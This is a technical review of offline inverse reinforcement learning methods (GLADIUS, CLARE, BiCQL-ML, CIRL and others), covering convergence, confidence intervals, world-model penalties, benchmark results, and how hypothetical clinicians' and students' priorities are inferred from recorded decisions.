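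They also prove that the algorithm converges to the globally best solution under certain conditions. The expert must follow the soft choice model, the analyst must know the anchor's reward, and the network must be able to represent the true action values. The network's outputs at the recorded states must also be adjustable independently of one another, which holds with high probability for sufficiently wide networks. The proof relies on the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which means that wherever the training loss is above its minimum, its slope is steep enough for further steps to reduce it. The part of the error that comes from limited data then falls with the square root of the number of rows, so halving it takes four times as many rows.

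The anchor also limits how much of the data helps fix the level of the action values. If waiting is the anchor, only 12% of the clinician's rows for low blood pressure help. For a clinician who waits once in 1,100 cases, hardly any do.

Kang and colleagues tested GLADIUS on a simulated version of Rust's bus problem. Mileage runs from 1 to 20, and maintenance each period costs an amount equal to the mileage. A new engine costs 5 and resets the mileage to 1. Otherwise, mileage rises by 1, 2, 3 or 4 units with equal probability. The simulated manager follows the soft choice model with a discount factor of 0.95. The table gives the average percentage error in the reward, with 100 decisions recorded for each bus.

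| Method | 50 buses | 1,000 buses | 5,000 buses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rust's method | 3.62 | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| Zeng and colleagues' method | 3.62 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| GLADIUS | 3.44 | 0.52 | 0.12 |
| SAmQ | 4.92 | 1.55 | ran out of memory |
| IQ-Learn | 114.13 | 112.98 | 119.18 |
| Behaviour cloning | 80.55 | 72.17 | 46.45 |

SAmQ, from 2023, groups similar states to make the calculation manageable. Surprisingly, GLADIUS beat the first two methods, even though they were given the exact dynamics and the fact that costs rise linearly with mileage. GLADIUS was clearly ahead with 5,000 buses, but with 50 the differences were well within the variation between runs.

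Kang and colleagues explain the result by noting that the manager replaces engines early, so the data consist mostly of low mileages, and the score weights each mileage by how often it appears. In a breakdown for 1,000 buses, mileage 1 appeared 7,994 times, mileage 8 once, and mileages 9 and 10 never. GLADIUS was very accurate at the low mileages. At mileage 10, where the true reward is −10, it estimated −9.36, while Rust's method gave −10.12. Rust's method extrapolated better because it was given the shape of the cost curve. An analyst who wants to know how the manager would treat a badly worn engine might prefer a method that scored worse on average.

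IQ-Learn's error hardly changed as the data grew a hundredfold, as expected if the penalty, rather than a shortage of data, determined its answer. The comparison is somewhat unfair to IQ-Learn and behaviour cloning, because neither method uses the anchor.

In a harder test, Kang and colleagues added irrelevant random variables to each state without telling the algorithm that they were irrelevant. With 1,000 buses and two such variables, GLADIUS had an error of 1.2%, against 1.8% for SAmQ. With 100 variables, GLADIUS had an error of 11.4%, and SAmQ could no longer run. This is a real advance, because Rust's method would have had to list more states than any computer could. But the added variables affected neither the rewards nor the mileage, whereas hospital measurements influence one another and the patient's prospects, which makes it harder to learn which ones to ignore.

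The convergence proof probably doesn't explain that success, because it requires the network to have at least as many adjustable weights as there are action values at the recorded states. The 100-variable test had two actions and 80,000 training rows, nearly all with distinct states, so the network would have needed about 160,000 weights. The network used in the test had two hidden layers of ten units, or roughly 1,200 weights if each variable is a single input.

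Kang and colleagues also tested how well GLADIUS, IQ-Learn and behaviour cloning copy an expert on simulated control tasks. They expected cloning to do best because it has less to learn, and they report that it consistently did, but their figures are more mixed. On a spacecraft-landing task, GLADIUS scored 107% of the expert's performance after one demonstration, against 103% for cloning, and cloning moved ahead only with seven demonstrations. All three methods matched the expert exactly on a pole-balancing task, but their reward errors in the bus tests ranged from below 1% to above 100%. A policy that performs well is therefore poor evidence that the reward behind it is correct.

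### Confidence intervals

GLADIUS estimates a reward but gives no margin of error for sampling. Standard formulas for that margin don't work well with neural networks and similar flexible methods, which smooth their estimates to avoid fitting noise. The smoothing biases the estimate, and the bias can shrink too slowly as the sample grows for an ordinary confidence interval to be valid.

van der Laan and colleagues correct for this bias. Since the logarithm of the choice probability can replace the reward in comparisons of policies, as they showed, the quantity of interest depends only on the choice probabilities and the dynamics, both of which the analyst can estimate from the log. For each of these, they calculate how sensitive the answer is to a small error, and use the data to estimate and remove the resulting bias.

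For example, suppose the estimate from a smoothed model is that the clinician treats 85% of patients, but the share in the log is 88%. The model's value gap is log(0.85 / 0.15) = 1.73. Near 85%, the gap changes by 1 / (0.85 × 0.15) = 7.84 for each unit of probability, so the correction is 0.03 × 7.84 = 0.24. The corrected gap is 1.97, much closer to the 1.99 calculated from the raw share. The remaining error is roughly proportional to the square of the original error, so it shrinks quickly as the model improves. With 1,000 patients, the 95% interval extends about 0.19 on either side of the corrected gap.

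In multi-step problems, a second correction accounts for errors in the estimated dynamics. Van der Laan and colleagues derive estimators for the value of a fixed policy, the value the expert could achieve with some options removed, and the weights of a reward fixed by an anchor or a similar convention. They prove that, in large samples, the confidence intervals have the stated coverage and no regular estimator is more precise under the same assumptions.

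Those assumptions are demanding. The expert must follow the soft choice model with a discount factor that the analyst knows. The dynamics must stay the same over time, and the machine learning estimates must improve fast enough as data accumulate. Every action must have a probability above some fixed minimum in every state. This last requirement is the hardest to meet in safety-critical work, where experts almost never take the worst actions. If the clinician's value gap were 4 instead of 2, only about 18 of 1,000 patients would wait, and the interval would widen to about 0.47 on either side. With the gap of 7 from the earlier example, patients who wait would be too rare for the large-sample theory to apply.

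The intervals also account only for sampling error. In the earlier example with scarce beds, the anchor's reward was wrong, so more data would just narrow the interval around the wrong answer for side effects.

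## Learned models of the world and penalties for unfamiliar cases

GLADIUS avoids modelling the dynamics, but many other methods start by fitting a *world model*, usually a neural network that predicts the next state from the current state and action. They then train policies inside this model instead of on patients. The model can learn from a second dataset as well as from the expert's records.

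*RENEW* (2026) describes the central weakness of this approach, *model exploitation*. A policy trained in an imperfect model can find transitions that the model gets wrong and earn high returns from them that don't occur in the real environment. This happens even if the model is right on average, because training favours errors that inflate returns. Suppose the standard treatment is worth 2, and a hospital has also tried 100 unusual drug combinations a few times each. All the combinations are really worth 0, but the model's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. There is a 90% chance that at least one combination looks better than the standard treatment, and the highest estimate averages 2.5.

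In inverse reinforcement learning, errors in the model distort the inferred reward as well as the policy, because the reward compensates for them, as it did with the faulty simulator. In a hypothetical log of 17 patients with low blood pressure, the clinician treated 15 (88%) and let two wait. Both waiting patients' blood pressure stayed low, but someone mistakenly charted one of them as stable, so in the model half of all waiting patients recover. If we hold the reward for side effects at its true value of −1, the model can match the treatment rate only if a stable patient is worth 6 instead of 3. Treating is then worth 5 and waiting 3, which gives the correct gap of 2. The fit is perfect, but the analyst reports that the clinician values stability twice as much as they do.

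Researchers had already developed defences for problems with a known reward. *Beyond Conservatism* (2026) lists three: MOReL discourages policies from entering uncertain regions, MOPO subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from the reward, and COMBO builds similar caution into policy training. This approach is called *conservatism* or *pessimism*. Inverse methods have adopted it but differ in where they apply the penalty.

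### A penalty outside the reward

The offline maximum likelihood method of Zeng and colleagues looks for the reward that makes the expert's recorded actions most likely. It assumes that the expert follows the soft choice model, but inside the learned world and with a penalty for unfamiliar actions. It works as follows:

1. **Fit the dynamics.** Train several neural networks on all the available transitions. Each network predicts the next state as a bell curve, with a centre and a spread.
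2. **Set the penalties.** Give each state and action a penalty that grows with the networks' uncertainty about what follows.
3. **Improve the policy.** Adjust it to earn more reward, minus the penalty and plus the usual entropy bonus, in simulated histories.
4. **Update the reward.** Take one of the expert's histories and simulate one from the current policy. Adjust the reward in the expert's favour, and return to step 3.

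This is the online loop moved into a model, with only a partial update of the policy in each round to save computation.

The results depend on how the analyst measures uncertainty. One option is the disagreement between the networks' predictions, which usually shrinks as data accumulate. But the networks are trained on the same records, so in the 17-patient log they could all predict the mischarted recovery. Following MOPO, Zeng and colleagues describe a penalty for their experiments equal to the largest spread that any network predicts. That spread also includes randomness in the outcomes themselves. If a drug works half the time, its result for the next patient is still unpredictable after a million cases, so this penalty would still apply.

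The expert's histories come from the real world and the policy's from the model, so the algorithm can maximise only an approximation to the likelihood. Zeng and colleagues prove that the error in this approximation is at most proportional to the model's average error over the states and actions the expert visits. The records therefore need to cover only those states and actions. That is still a lot to cover, because an expert who follows the soft choice model sometimes takes every available action in every state they reach, and the formal result requires a minimum number of cases of each.

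Halving the permitted error quadruples the number of transitions the theorem requires. That number also rises more than 10,000-fold when the discount factor goes from 0.9 to 0.99, so it is little help in estimating how much data a real project needs.

If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the method comes close to the highest possible likelihood, given enough data and computation. For more general rewards, such as the neural networks in the experiments, the proof shows only that the algorithm approaches a point where small changes to the reward no longer improve the likelihood. The theorem doesn't show in either case that the reward is the expert's. It compares the result with the best reward under the same model and penalty, so a mistake in either can also distort that best reward. A high likelihood also doesn't settle which of several rewards that differ only by shaping is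 the expert's.

Kang considers the penalty the method's one substantive new ingredient and finds it useful because it restrains guesses about states the log doesn't cover. But the penalty is separate from how the method estimates rewards, and an analyst could add it to almost any other estimator, including GLADIUS.

### A penalty inside the reward

Yue, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *CLARE*, write the caution into the reward itself. Their algorithm also fits a world model and alternates between policy and reward, but it chooses the reward that minimises

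(average reward in simulation) − (average reward in the expert's records) − (average of β × reward in all the records)

with a scaling factor and a penalty on large rewards left out here. Actions that the policy takes only in simulation lose reward, and recorded actions gain it. The weight β, set separately for each row of the data, controls how much. With β at zero everywhere, the method becomes ordinary maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning inside the model.

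Yue and colleagues choose the weights using a bound on how far the policy's return can fall short of the expert's. One part of the bound measures the model's error in the states the policy visits, and another measures how far the policy's state visits differ from the expert's. A third part, the sampling error in the expert's records, doesn't depend on the policy. The first two parts can conflict, because the expert may visit states that the model gets badly wrong, and a policy that avoids those states departs from the expert's behaviour.

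The best compromise follows the expert's visits except where the model is too inaccurate. Moving a visit away from the expert's pattern adds 2 to the bound, so it is worthwhile only if it reduces model error's contribution by more than 2. CLARE moves visits that meet this condition to the states and actions where the model is most accurate.

In the 17-patient log, the model's recovery rate for waiting patients is wrong by 50 percentage points. With a discount factor of 0.9, the formula turns this error into a penalty of 9, compared with 0 for treating. CLARE would therefore drop the two waiting patients and try to match a clinician who always treats. Dropping them keeps the mischarted row from inflating the worth of a stable patient, but it also discards the only evidence of how strongly the clinician preferred treatment.

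That calculation uses the model's true error, which nobody knows in practice. CLARE substitutes the largest spread predicted by its networks, and the analyst chooses a threshold above which a row counts as uncertain. In one of the paper's tests, stricter thresholds gave better policies, but the effect varied between tasks, so Yue and colleagues recommend tuning the threshold. An offline analyst can't tune it in the obvious way, by running the resulting policies to see which does best.

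### Conservative values without a policy

Park (2025), in *BiCQL-ML*, removes both the world model and the explicit policy. The algorithm learns action values and a reward, and alternates between two steps:

- Fit the action values to the current reward, with an extra term that lowers the values of actions in general and raises those of recorded actions. This is *conservative Q-learning*, a method from ordinary offline reinforcement learning.
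- Fit the reward to whatever the action values imply, using the same rearranged equation as IQ-Learn.

The extra term is a constant times [log Σ exp Q(s, b) − Q(s, a)], where a is the recorded action and the sum is over all actions b. If the clinician treats, and the values of treating and not treating are 2 and 0, the difference is 2.13 − 2 = 0.13. Under the soft choice model, the probability of treating is 0.88, and −log 0.88 is also 0.13. Behaviour cloning minimises this same quantity, so under that model the conservative term is a constant times the behaviour cloning loss. In the algorithm as Park lists it, the term applies to all the records, so if other people supplied some of them, the action values will partly imitate those people.

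Park originally wanted the reward step to maximise the likelihood of the expert's actions, but acknowledges that this objective gives no signal while the action values are held fixed. Park instead makes the reward agree with the action values, regardless of their overall level in each state. Park proves that the procedure settles on a single reward, assuming that every round brings any two candidate rewards closer together. To show that the expert is optimal under this reward, Park also assumes that the demonstrations determine it uniquely. Shaping violates this uniqueness assumption unless the chosen form of the reward happens to rule shaping out.

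### Results on simulated robots

Nearly all tests of these methods use MuJoCo, a physics simulator, with robots such as a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker, a four-legged ant and a running "half-cheetah". D4RL, a public collection, supplies recordings of policies with different levels of skill. Researchers hide the true reward during training, then run the trained policy in the simulator and add up the true reward it earns.

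Zeng and colleagues gave each method five full expert runs, totalling 5,000 steps. The two model-based methods also received a much larger set of transitions, either from a moderately skilled policy ("medium") or from a mixture that included expert runs ("medium-expert"). Behaviour cloning and ValueDICE, an imitation method that matches how often the expert visits each state and action, used only the expert's runs. The table shows each method's average score as a share of the expert's.

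| Robot and extra data | Zeng and colleagues' method | CLARE | ValueDICE | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, medium | 63% | 7% | 9% | 37% |
| Half-cheetah, medium-expert | 92% | 5% | 9% | 37% |
| Walker, medium | 74% | 4% | 59% | 43% |
| Walker, medium-expert | 78% | 18% | 59% | 43% |
| Hopper, medium | 70% | 86% | 88% | 80% |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 95% | 95% | 88% | 80% |

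The new method won by wide margins on two robots but came last on the hopper with medium data. Its advantage was largest when demonstrations were scarce. With a single expert run and medium-expert data, it reached between 77% and 95% of the expert's score on the three robots, while cloning reached about 24% on each.

Adding expert demonstrations helped much less than using data with better coverage. On the half-cheetah with medium data, the score was 7,690 with one expert run and 7,706 with ten. With five runs, switching from medium to medium-expert data raised the score from 7,641 to 11,231. This fits the theory, which requires the model to be accurate in the states the expert visits. The result is discouraging for hospitals, where the analyst can't obtain a better second dataset.

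CLARE scored far higher in its own paper, reaching 4,889 on the half-cheetah with 5,000 expert steps and 5,000 medium steps, about twice the score of cloning. In the tests by Zeng and colleagues, it scored 841 with the same number of expert steps but around a million medium ones. They attribute the low score to the way CLARE matches the combined data, and its formula for the weights supports that explanation. CLARE takes the share of expert rows where the model's predictions are uncertain and spreads it evenly over all the rows where they are confident. If the predictions are uncertain for 80% of the expert rows, 80% of the target moves to the confident rows, and in a dataset like the one Zeng and colleagues used, nearly all of that goes to the mediocre policy that produced the medium steps.

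The baselines also vary too much for margins from different papers to be compared reliably. With about 10,000 expert steps on the half-cheetah, behaviour cloning scored 242 in the tests by Yue and colleagues and 4,936 in those by Zeng and colleagues. Yue and colleagues also put COMBO inside the standard inverse loop, and it scored close to zero on most tasks even with expert data. They concluded that borrowing a conservative policy method isn't enough. But Zeng and colleagues did much the same with MOPO and got the results in the table, so the failure may have been specific to that combination.

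Park compared BiCQL-ML with cloning, ValueDICE and an adversarial imitation method called DAC, but not with CLARE or the method of Zeng and colleagues. The paper gives learning curves instead of a table of scores. With one expert run, BiCQL-ML finished ahead on the hopper, walker and ant, and ValueDICE was slightly ahead on the half-cheetah. With ten runs, ValueDICE came close to BiCQL-ML on the half-cheetah and hopper. Park judged each learned reward by training a new policy on it with a standard online algorithm, so the policy that earned the score probably learned by trial and error in the simulator, even though the reward came from a fixed log.

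These older tasks have become less useful for telling methods apart. *Minimal Ingredients for Reward Assignment from Expert Demonstrations* (2025) used a single expert run to label other recordings with rewards, then trained policies offline on the labeled recordings. On the half-cheetah's medium-expert data, five of the six results in its comparison lie between 88 and 92, on a scale where 100 is expert performance. The method of Zeng and colleagues scored about the same in 2023.

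*Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) trains each component once, on the frozen output of the components before it, instead of alternating between reward and policy. This prevents the reward and policy from repeatedly adapting to each other's mistakes, though an error in an early stage still affects every later one. Its baselines still include CLARE and the method of Zeng and colleagues. In two of its tests, a simulated maze and a robot arm in a kitchen, it evaluates rewards by training a policy in the original environment, so these tests can't show whether the rewards would still work under new dynamics.

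### When the method's caution looks like the expert's

A penalty changes what the analyst infers about the expert, even when the world model is correct. The table covers the same 17 patients, with the reward for side effects again held at −1. It shows how large the reward for a stable patient must be to explain the clinician's choices when the method of Zeng and colleagues penalizes waiting.

| Penalty on waiting | Stable patient, if the model is correct | Stable patient, if half of waiting patients recover in the model |
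|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 6 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |

With the mischarted row, a penalty of 1.5 happens to give the right answer of 3. With a correct model, the same penalty halves the estimated worth of a stable patient, because it accounts for part of the clinician's preference for treatment. A penalty of 3 accounts for all of that preference, so the clinician seems not to care what happens to the patient. Every entry in the table reproduces the 88% treatment rate, so we can't tell from the log which penalty is right.

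CLARE, by contrast, includes its penalty in the reward, so an auditor could mistake a low reward for waiting for the clinician's own dislike of waiting. The pessimistic method of Zhao, Wang and Bai carries the same risk. Yue and colleagues found that policies trained in the real simulator on CLARE's reward behaved more stably than policies trained on the true reward. They explain that the learned reward is conservative and so penalises risks. This is useful for training, but it means that the reward contains caution that was not part of the expert's goals.

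A clinician may also avoid waiting because it is unfamiliar, in which case the penalty resembles a real motive. But the clinician's sense of what is familiar comes from a whole career, whereas the penalty is based on one hospital's records. A treatment the clinician used hundreds of times elsewhere could be almost absent from those records and receive a large penalty.

When training a policy, a penalty still seems the right default if errors can be seriously harmful. Suppose the model estimates the value of an unusual drug combination at 2.5, but there is a one in ten chance that its true value is a disastrous −20. Its expected value is then only 0.25, compared with 2 for standard treatment. A policy trained without a penalty would choose the combination because its estimated value is higher. A policy trained with a large enough penalty would choose standard treatment, giving up a possible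 gain of 0.5 to avoid a possible loss of 22. Most patients would presumably accept that trade.

The objection to these penalties is that they treat whatever the expert never tried as bad. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) argues that existing methods often produce overly pessimistic policies. It proposes a method without pessimism that tries to generalise beyond the data while still keeping the policy from exploiting the model's errors. The paper assumes a known reward, but the objection applies at least as strongly to inverse methods, because the reward they learn already depends on the expert's habits. If many patients would recover without treatment but the expert rarely waited to see, a penalised policy may go on treating them. The hospital's new records would then contain even fewer untreated patients, so the next policy trained on them would also have little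 evidence about waiting.

No penalty can determine whether those patients would recover, because no method can learn an action's consequences from records that lack it. *Beyond Conservatism* therefore proposes RECON, which keeps the penalty for the policy it deploys but improves the model by collecting new data online. A hospital that can't collect new data this way can at least refit the reward under several penalties. If the reward for a stable patient moves from 3 to 1.5 as the penalty changes, as in the table, the board should not treat either number as a measurement of what its clinicians value.

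## Inferring one person's priorities from their decisions

Analysts write the reward as a weighted sum of outcomes. Each weight is the value the person places on one unit of an outcome, and the ratio of two weights is the rate at which the person trades one outcome for the other, such as how much benefit a clinician wants before accepting a given amount of harm. A hospital board would find this rate much easier to discuss than a reward with a separate number for every state and action.

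Suppose the drug's expected benefit and harm differ from patient to patient, and call the clinician's weights w_b and w_h. If waiting has a value of 0, the soft choice model gives

log-odds of treating = w_b × benefit − w_h × harm

The log-odds are the logarithm of the treated share divided by the untreated share. Clinician A treats 88% of patients with a benefit of 3 and a harm of 1, and 50% of patients with a benefit of 1 and a harm of 1. The log-odds are 2 and 0, so

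3w_b − w_h = 2

w_b − w_h = 0

and both weights are 1. Clinician B treats 73% of the first group and 12% of the second. The log-odds are 1 and −2, which gives weights of 1.5 for benefit and 3.5 for harm. A accepts one unit of harm for one unit of benefit, while B wants about 2.3 units of benefit. B therefore gives harm more than twice the relative weight that A does.

An analyst can use the weights to predict decisions about other kinds of patients. The top two rows come from the records, and the bottom two are predictions.

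| Benefit | Harm | A treats | B treats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 88% | 73% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 12% |
| 2 | 1 | 73% | 38% |
| 3 | 2 | 73% | 8% |

Only the ratio of the two weights allows a fair comparison between people. B's higher weight on benefit doesn't show that B cares more about benefit than A does, because B may just choose more consistently, which would multiply both weights by the same factor. The ratio depends on the units. Measuring harm in days of nausea instead of weeks makes the weight on harm one-seventh as large.

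### Estimating what each action would have done

The example takes each patient's benefit and harm as given. Real records show what happened after the treatment a patient received, but not what would have happened after another. Bica, Hüyük and colleagues (2020), in *Learning "What-If" Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, estimate these missing outcomes and use them as the features of the reward. Their method, counterfactual inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), builds on Abbeel and Ng's matching of feature totals and works as follows:

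1. Train a model on the log that takes a patient's history and a possible action, and predicts the next measurements, such as tumour volume and side effects. The reward is a weighted sum of these predictions.
2. Add up the discounted predictions along each recorded history and average them over patients. This gives the expert's totals.
3. Choose random weights and train a policy that does as well as possible under them, with the model supplying the outcomes.
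4. Estimate the totals that this candidate policy would produce, again with the model.
5. Subtract the candidate's totals from the expert's to get new weights, and return to step 3. If the expert's patients accumulate 4 units of tumour and 3 of side effects, and the candidate's accumulate 6 and 4, the new weights are −2 and −1.

In later rounds, the method subtracts a blend of the earlier candidates' totals from the expert's totals. It stops when the two are close enough, and keeps the weights whose policy came closest to the expert's totals.

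The fourth step uses temporal-difference learning, like the earlier offline methods. But CIRL doesn't need to start from a clone of the expert, because it uses a model to predict what would follow any action. These predictions may still be poor for rare actions.

The first step is harder than ordinary prediction because clinicians choose whom to treat. Suppose half of 200 patients are severely ill, and clinicians treat 80 of the severe cases and 20 of the mild ones. Treatment lowers the risk of a complication from 70% to 50% in severe cases and from 30% to 10% in mild ones. Yet 42% of treated patients have a complication, against 38% of untreated patients, so treatment looks harmful.

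One correction weights each patient by 1 divided by the chance of the treatment they received. A treated severe case counts 1.25 times and a treated mild case counts five times. The weighted complication rates are 30% with treatment and 50% without, which are correct for the whole group. Bica and colleagues instead use a neural network that summarises each patient's history so that the next treatment can't be predicted from the summary. The problem recurs at every step in a long illness, because earlier treatments change the measurements that guide later ones.

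Both corrections rely on three standard assumptions:

- The recorded outcome is the one that the recorded action would produce.
- Every action has some chance of occurring after every history.
- The records include everything that affected both the choice of action and the outcome.

A hidden influence of this kind, called a confounder, would distort the predicted outcomes and therefore the weights. CIRL also assumes that the analyst knows the discount factor, that the reward is a weighted sum, and that the weights stay constant throughout a patient's treatment. Bica and colleagues present the weights as a description of how clinicians effectively behave, and CIRL does not assume that clinicians calculate any of this themselves.

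A less obvious simplification is that the method extends each history with the average predicted outcome rather than one of the possible outcomes. If a drug cures half of all patients, the method plans the next step for a half-cured patient. No such patient exists, and a clinician would treat cured and uncured patients quite differently.

### Results on simulated tumours and real antibiotics

Bica and colleagues first tested CIRL on simulated patients, for whom they knew the true weights. Treatment shrank a tumour but increased side effects, and each dose kept working for five steps. In the main test, the simulated doctor weighted tumour volume at −0.3 and side effects at −0.7. They generated 10,000 patient histories and trained each method ten times.

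CIRL recovered the weights most accurately. A method that used the patient's history but did not correct its predictions for the doctor's choices also found the right trade-off, though its estimates varied much more between runs. The same method failed when it used only the current measurements, which is unsurprising when past doses are still affecting the patient.

Those weights also depend on the units used. Tumour volume could reach 50 and side effects 15, and the researchers rescaled both to run from 0 to 1. On the rescaled numbers, side effects count 2.3 times as much as tumour volume. On the original scales, if both start at zero, one unit of side effects counts 7.8 times as much as one unit of tumour volume.

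The table shows how often each method chose the same action as the expert and the total reward its policy earned in the main simulated test. The simulated doctor earned −2.72. "Successor features" is Lee and colleagues' 2019 method, which doesn't produce readable weights.

| Method | Simulated actions matched | Simulated reward | Hospital actions matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIRL | 81.8% | −2.89 | 83.4% |
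| Ordinary predictions, with history | 77.8% | −3.23 | 77.5% |
| Successor features, with history | 76.3% | −3.31 | 75.3% |
| Successor features | 75.4% | −3.56 | 73.5% |
| Ordinary predictions, current measurements only | 62.5% | −3.78 | 70.1% |

CIRL also earned the most reward in five other simulated settings, with different weights and discount factors, but its lead was sometimes small. These tests suited the method because the true reward was a weighted sum of the two outcomes it used, there were no confounders, and the outcomes were nearly certain. Random variation was about 0.1 in tumours that started at around 30, so planning for the average patient did little harm.

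The hospital data covered 6,631 intensive care patients from the MIMIC-III archive who had received antibiotics. Here CIRL gave the largest weight to reducing temperature and the second largest to white blood cell count. Bica and colleagues note that this agrees with clinical practice, since fever and a high white cell count are warning signs of sepsis, and doctors often stop antibiotics when temperature and cell count return to normal.

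This agreement is reassuring, but it doesn't show whether the doctors were trying to lower temperature or using it as a sign of something else. Doctors presumably give antibiotics to a feverish patient because the fever suggests an infection that could kill. A doctor who mainly wanted to lower the temperature could prescribe paracetamol. If the records have no direct measure of infection, a method that must explain every decision by its effects on recorded measurements will put the weight on temperature. A board that read the result as a list of priorities would conclude that its doctors care more about fever than about anything else in the study.

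### Rewards in the form that clinicians use

A weighted sum assumes a constant rate of exchange, so raising blood pressure by ten points would be equally valuable whether the patient was in danger or already healthy. In *Interpretable Batch IRL to Extract Clinician Goals in ICU Hypotension Management*, Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez drop this assumption. They studied how clinicians treat dangerously low blood pressure with fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise it. The intensive care doctors they interviewed thought in categories, such as whether a blood pressure was acceptable or concerning.

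Their reward has the same form. A neural network divides each measurement into a few ranges, learns where the boundaries fall, and assigns a reward to every combination of ranges, such as high blood pressure with low urine output. Eighteen measurements with three ranges each would give about 387 million combinations. To keep the result readable, the researchers add a penalty that pushes most rewards to zero and leaves only those with strong support.

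They fit the reward with an offline version of the adversarial method of Fu, Luo and Levine. This version simulates the learner's policy from the log instead of running it. To simulate the result of an action, the algorithm finds the most similar recorded patients who received that action and uses what happened to one of them. This prevents the simulation from generating patients unlike any in the data. Training starts with a clone of the clinicians' behaviour to avoid the cold-start problem.

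The data came from 16,502 adults in MIMIC-III, recorded in half-hour steps. A clinical expert who reviewed the learned reward could confirm that parts of it made sense, including features he might have forgotten to list himself, and identify other parts as possible artefacts. This check is useful because people tend to leave out goals that seem obvious to them. But it is weak evidence that the reward is right, because several different rewards could seem plausible to the same doctor.

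In the study's example of a forgotten goal, a doctor might say that a vasopressor is meant to raise blood pressure but forget to mention that the dose should stay low because high doses are risky. The readable part of the reward depends only on the patient's measurements, so it can reflect this caution only if the harm shows up in those measurements.

### One person, a group, or something in between

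Both hospital studies fitted one reward to the decisions of many clinicians, which can produce weights that match none of them. If A and B each see half the patients, the combined records show treatment rates of about 81% and 31%. Fitting one set of weights to these rates gives a clinician who wants 1.7 units of benefit for each unit of harm, which is true of neither A nor B.

An alternative is to fit each person separately, which needs no assumption about how people resemble one another but can need many records. A and B differ greatly, so about 25 patients of each kind per clinician would give roughly an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If one clinician wanted 1 unit of benefit per unit of harm and another wanted 1.2, an 80% chance would require about 1,400 patients of each kind from both. These figures assume only two weights and exact knowledge of benefits and harms. Fitting separate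 weights with CIRL would take more records, and few doctors will produce close to the 10,000 histories used in its simulated test.

Clustering reduces the burden by assuming that people fall into a few groups with shared priorities. Babes and colleagues proposed a method of this kind in 2011, which alternates between two steps:

1. Given the current reward for each group, calculate the probability that each person's decisions came from that group.
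2. Given those probabilities, refit each group's reward, counting each person in proportion to their probability of belonging to it.

Suppose the analyst has already found two groups, one with A's weights and one with B's, and considers them equally common. A new clinician sees three patients with a benefit of 1 and a harm of 1, and treats two of them. The probability of those decisions is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125 under A's weights and 0.12 × 0.12 × 0.88 = 0.013 under B's. The clinician therefore has a 91% chance of belonging to A's group. Three decisions are enough for this estimate only because the method assumes that every clinician belongs to one of the two groups. It would also place a clinician with priorities unlike either group's in one of them.

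Islam uses this approach to study the choices that students make in tutoring software. Earlier work had suggested that some students try to learn as much as possible while others try to finish quickly, but it could handle only 17 features, each with a few possible values. Islam's method, EM-EDM, handles more than 140 continuous features because it replaces the reward-fitting step with one that learns a policy for each group directly from the log.

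With 53 student histories, EM-EDM predicted students' decisions better than four other imitation methods and two policies that offline reinforcement learning had produced from 2,716 and 1,819 histories. Its advantage over those two policies is little evidence about reinforcement learning in general, since they aimed to improve learning and not to predict students' decisions. In a second test, groups found in one semester helped predict students' choices in a later one, and as few as 24 histories were enough to learn distinct policies. But EM-EDM produces a policy for each group, so it doesn't give the rates at which students trade learning for time.

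Islam also chose the 53 histories from students who had learned well. This makes sense for building a tutor, but the groups therefore describe only successful students' strategies. An auditor who selected clinicians by how well their patients did would learn nothing about the priorities of the clinicians left out.

Partial pooling is a compromise between separate fits and clusters. Each person has their own weights, but the analyst assumes that these come from a common distribution, so people with few records borrow information from everyone else. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf used this idea in 2011, with a separate reward for each demonstration and a shared prior. The simplest version takes a weighted average of the person's own estimate and the group's mean:

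pooled estimate = group mean + k × (own estimate − group mean)

where k = (variance between people) / (variance between people + sampling variance of the person's own estimate)

Suppose the clinicians in a hospital want 1.5 units of benefit per unit of harm on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The estimate from a new clinician's own records is 2.5, with a standard error of 1. Then k is 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.2, and the pooled estimate is 1.7. With 16 times as many records, the standard error falls to 0.25, k rises to 0.8, and the pooled estimate is 2.3.

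Pooling usually reduces the average error across a hospital, and it works with only a few records per person. It is less suitable for finding outliers, who are often the clinicians an auditor is looking for. If that new clinician really does want 2.5 units of benefit, the first pooled estimate hides most of what makes them unusual. For audits, it seems better to report the separate estimate, with its margin of error, next to the pooled one.

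### Priorities that change during a case

All of these approaches assume that a person's priorities stay fixed, at least within one case. Islam argues that they often change. A student may begin a session by asking for help and later prefer to work alone, and a clinician's aims may change as a patient gets worse. The THEMES method therefore divides each history into phases and clusters the phases instead of the people. Islam reports that it outperformed methods with a single fixed reward on one educational and three clinical datasets.

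A model that lets priorities change between phases can predict decisions better even when the person's priorities stay the same. A clinician who always wants to avoid organ failure will act differently when it becomes likely. If the analyst's reward leaves organ failure out, this will look like a new goal, and a model with several phases will fit better. A reward like Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez's, which can value a change differently in different states, might explain the same decisions with constant priorities. Adding phases also leaves fewer decisions for estimating each phase's weights.

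Two further methods in Islam's dissertation use information about how well each case turned out. HALIDE gives more influence to students who learned more, and Islam found that adding weaker students' histories without this ranking made the policies worse. CCHAL also pairs successful histories with failed ones and looks for a reward that ranks the successful ones higher. These comparisons come from recorded results rather than stated preferences. Both methods may well produce better policies, but the inferred reward then reflects the analyst's measure of success as well as the priorities of the people in the records.

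### What a value means and how much it counts

An apparent difference in weights can also come from a disagreement about facts or definitions. B's decisions fit a relative weight of 2.3 on harm, but they fit equally well if B weighs benefit and harm equally and believes that the drug does 2.3 times as much harm as the analyst assumed. B might also count more things as harm, such as the burden on the patient's family. The board would want to handle these cases differently, because training might correct a mistaken belief but wouldn't settle a difference in values.

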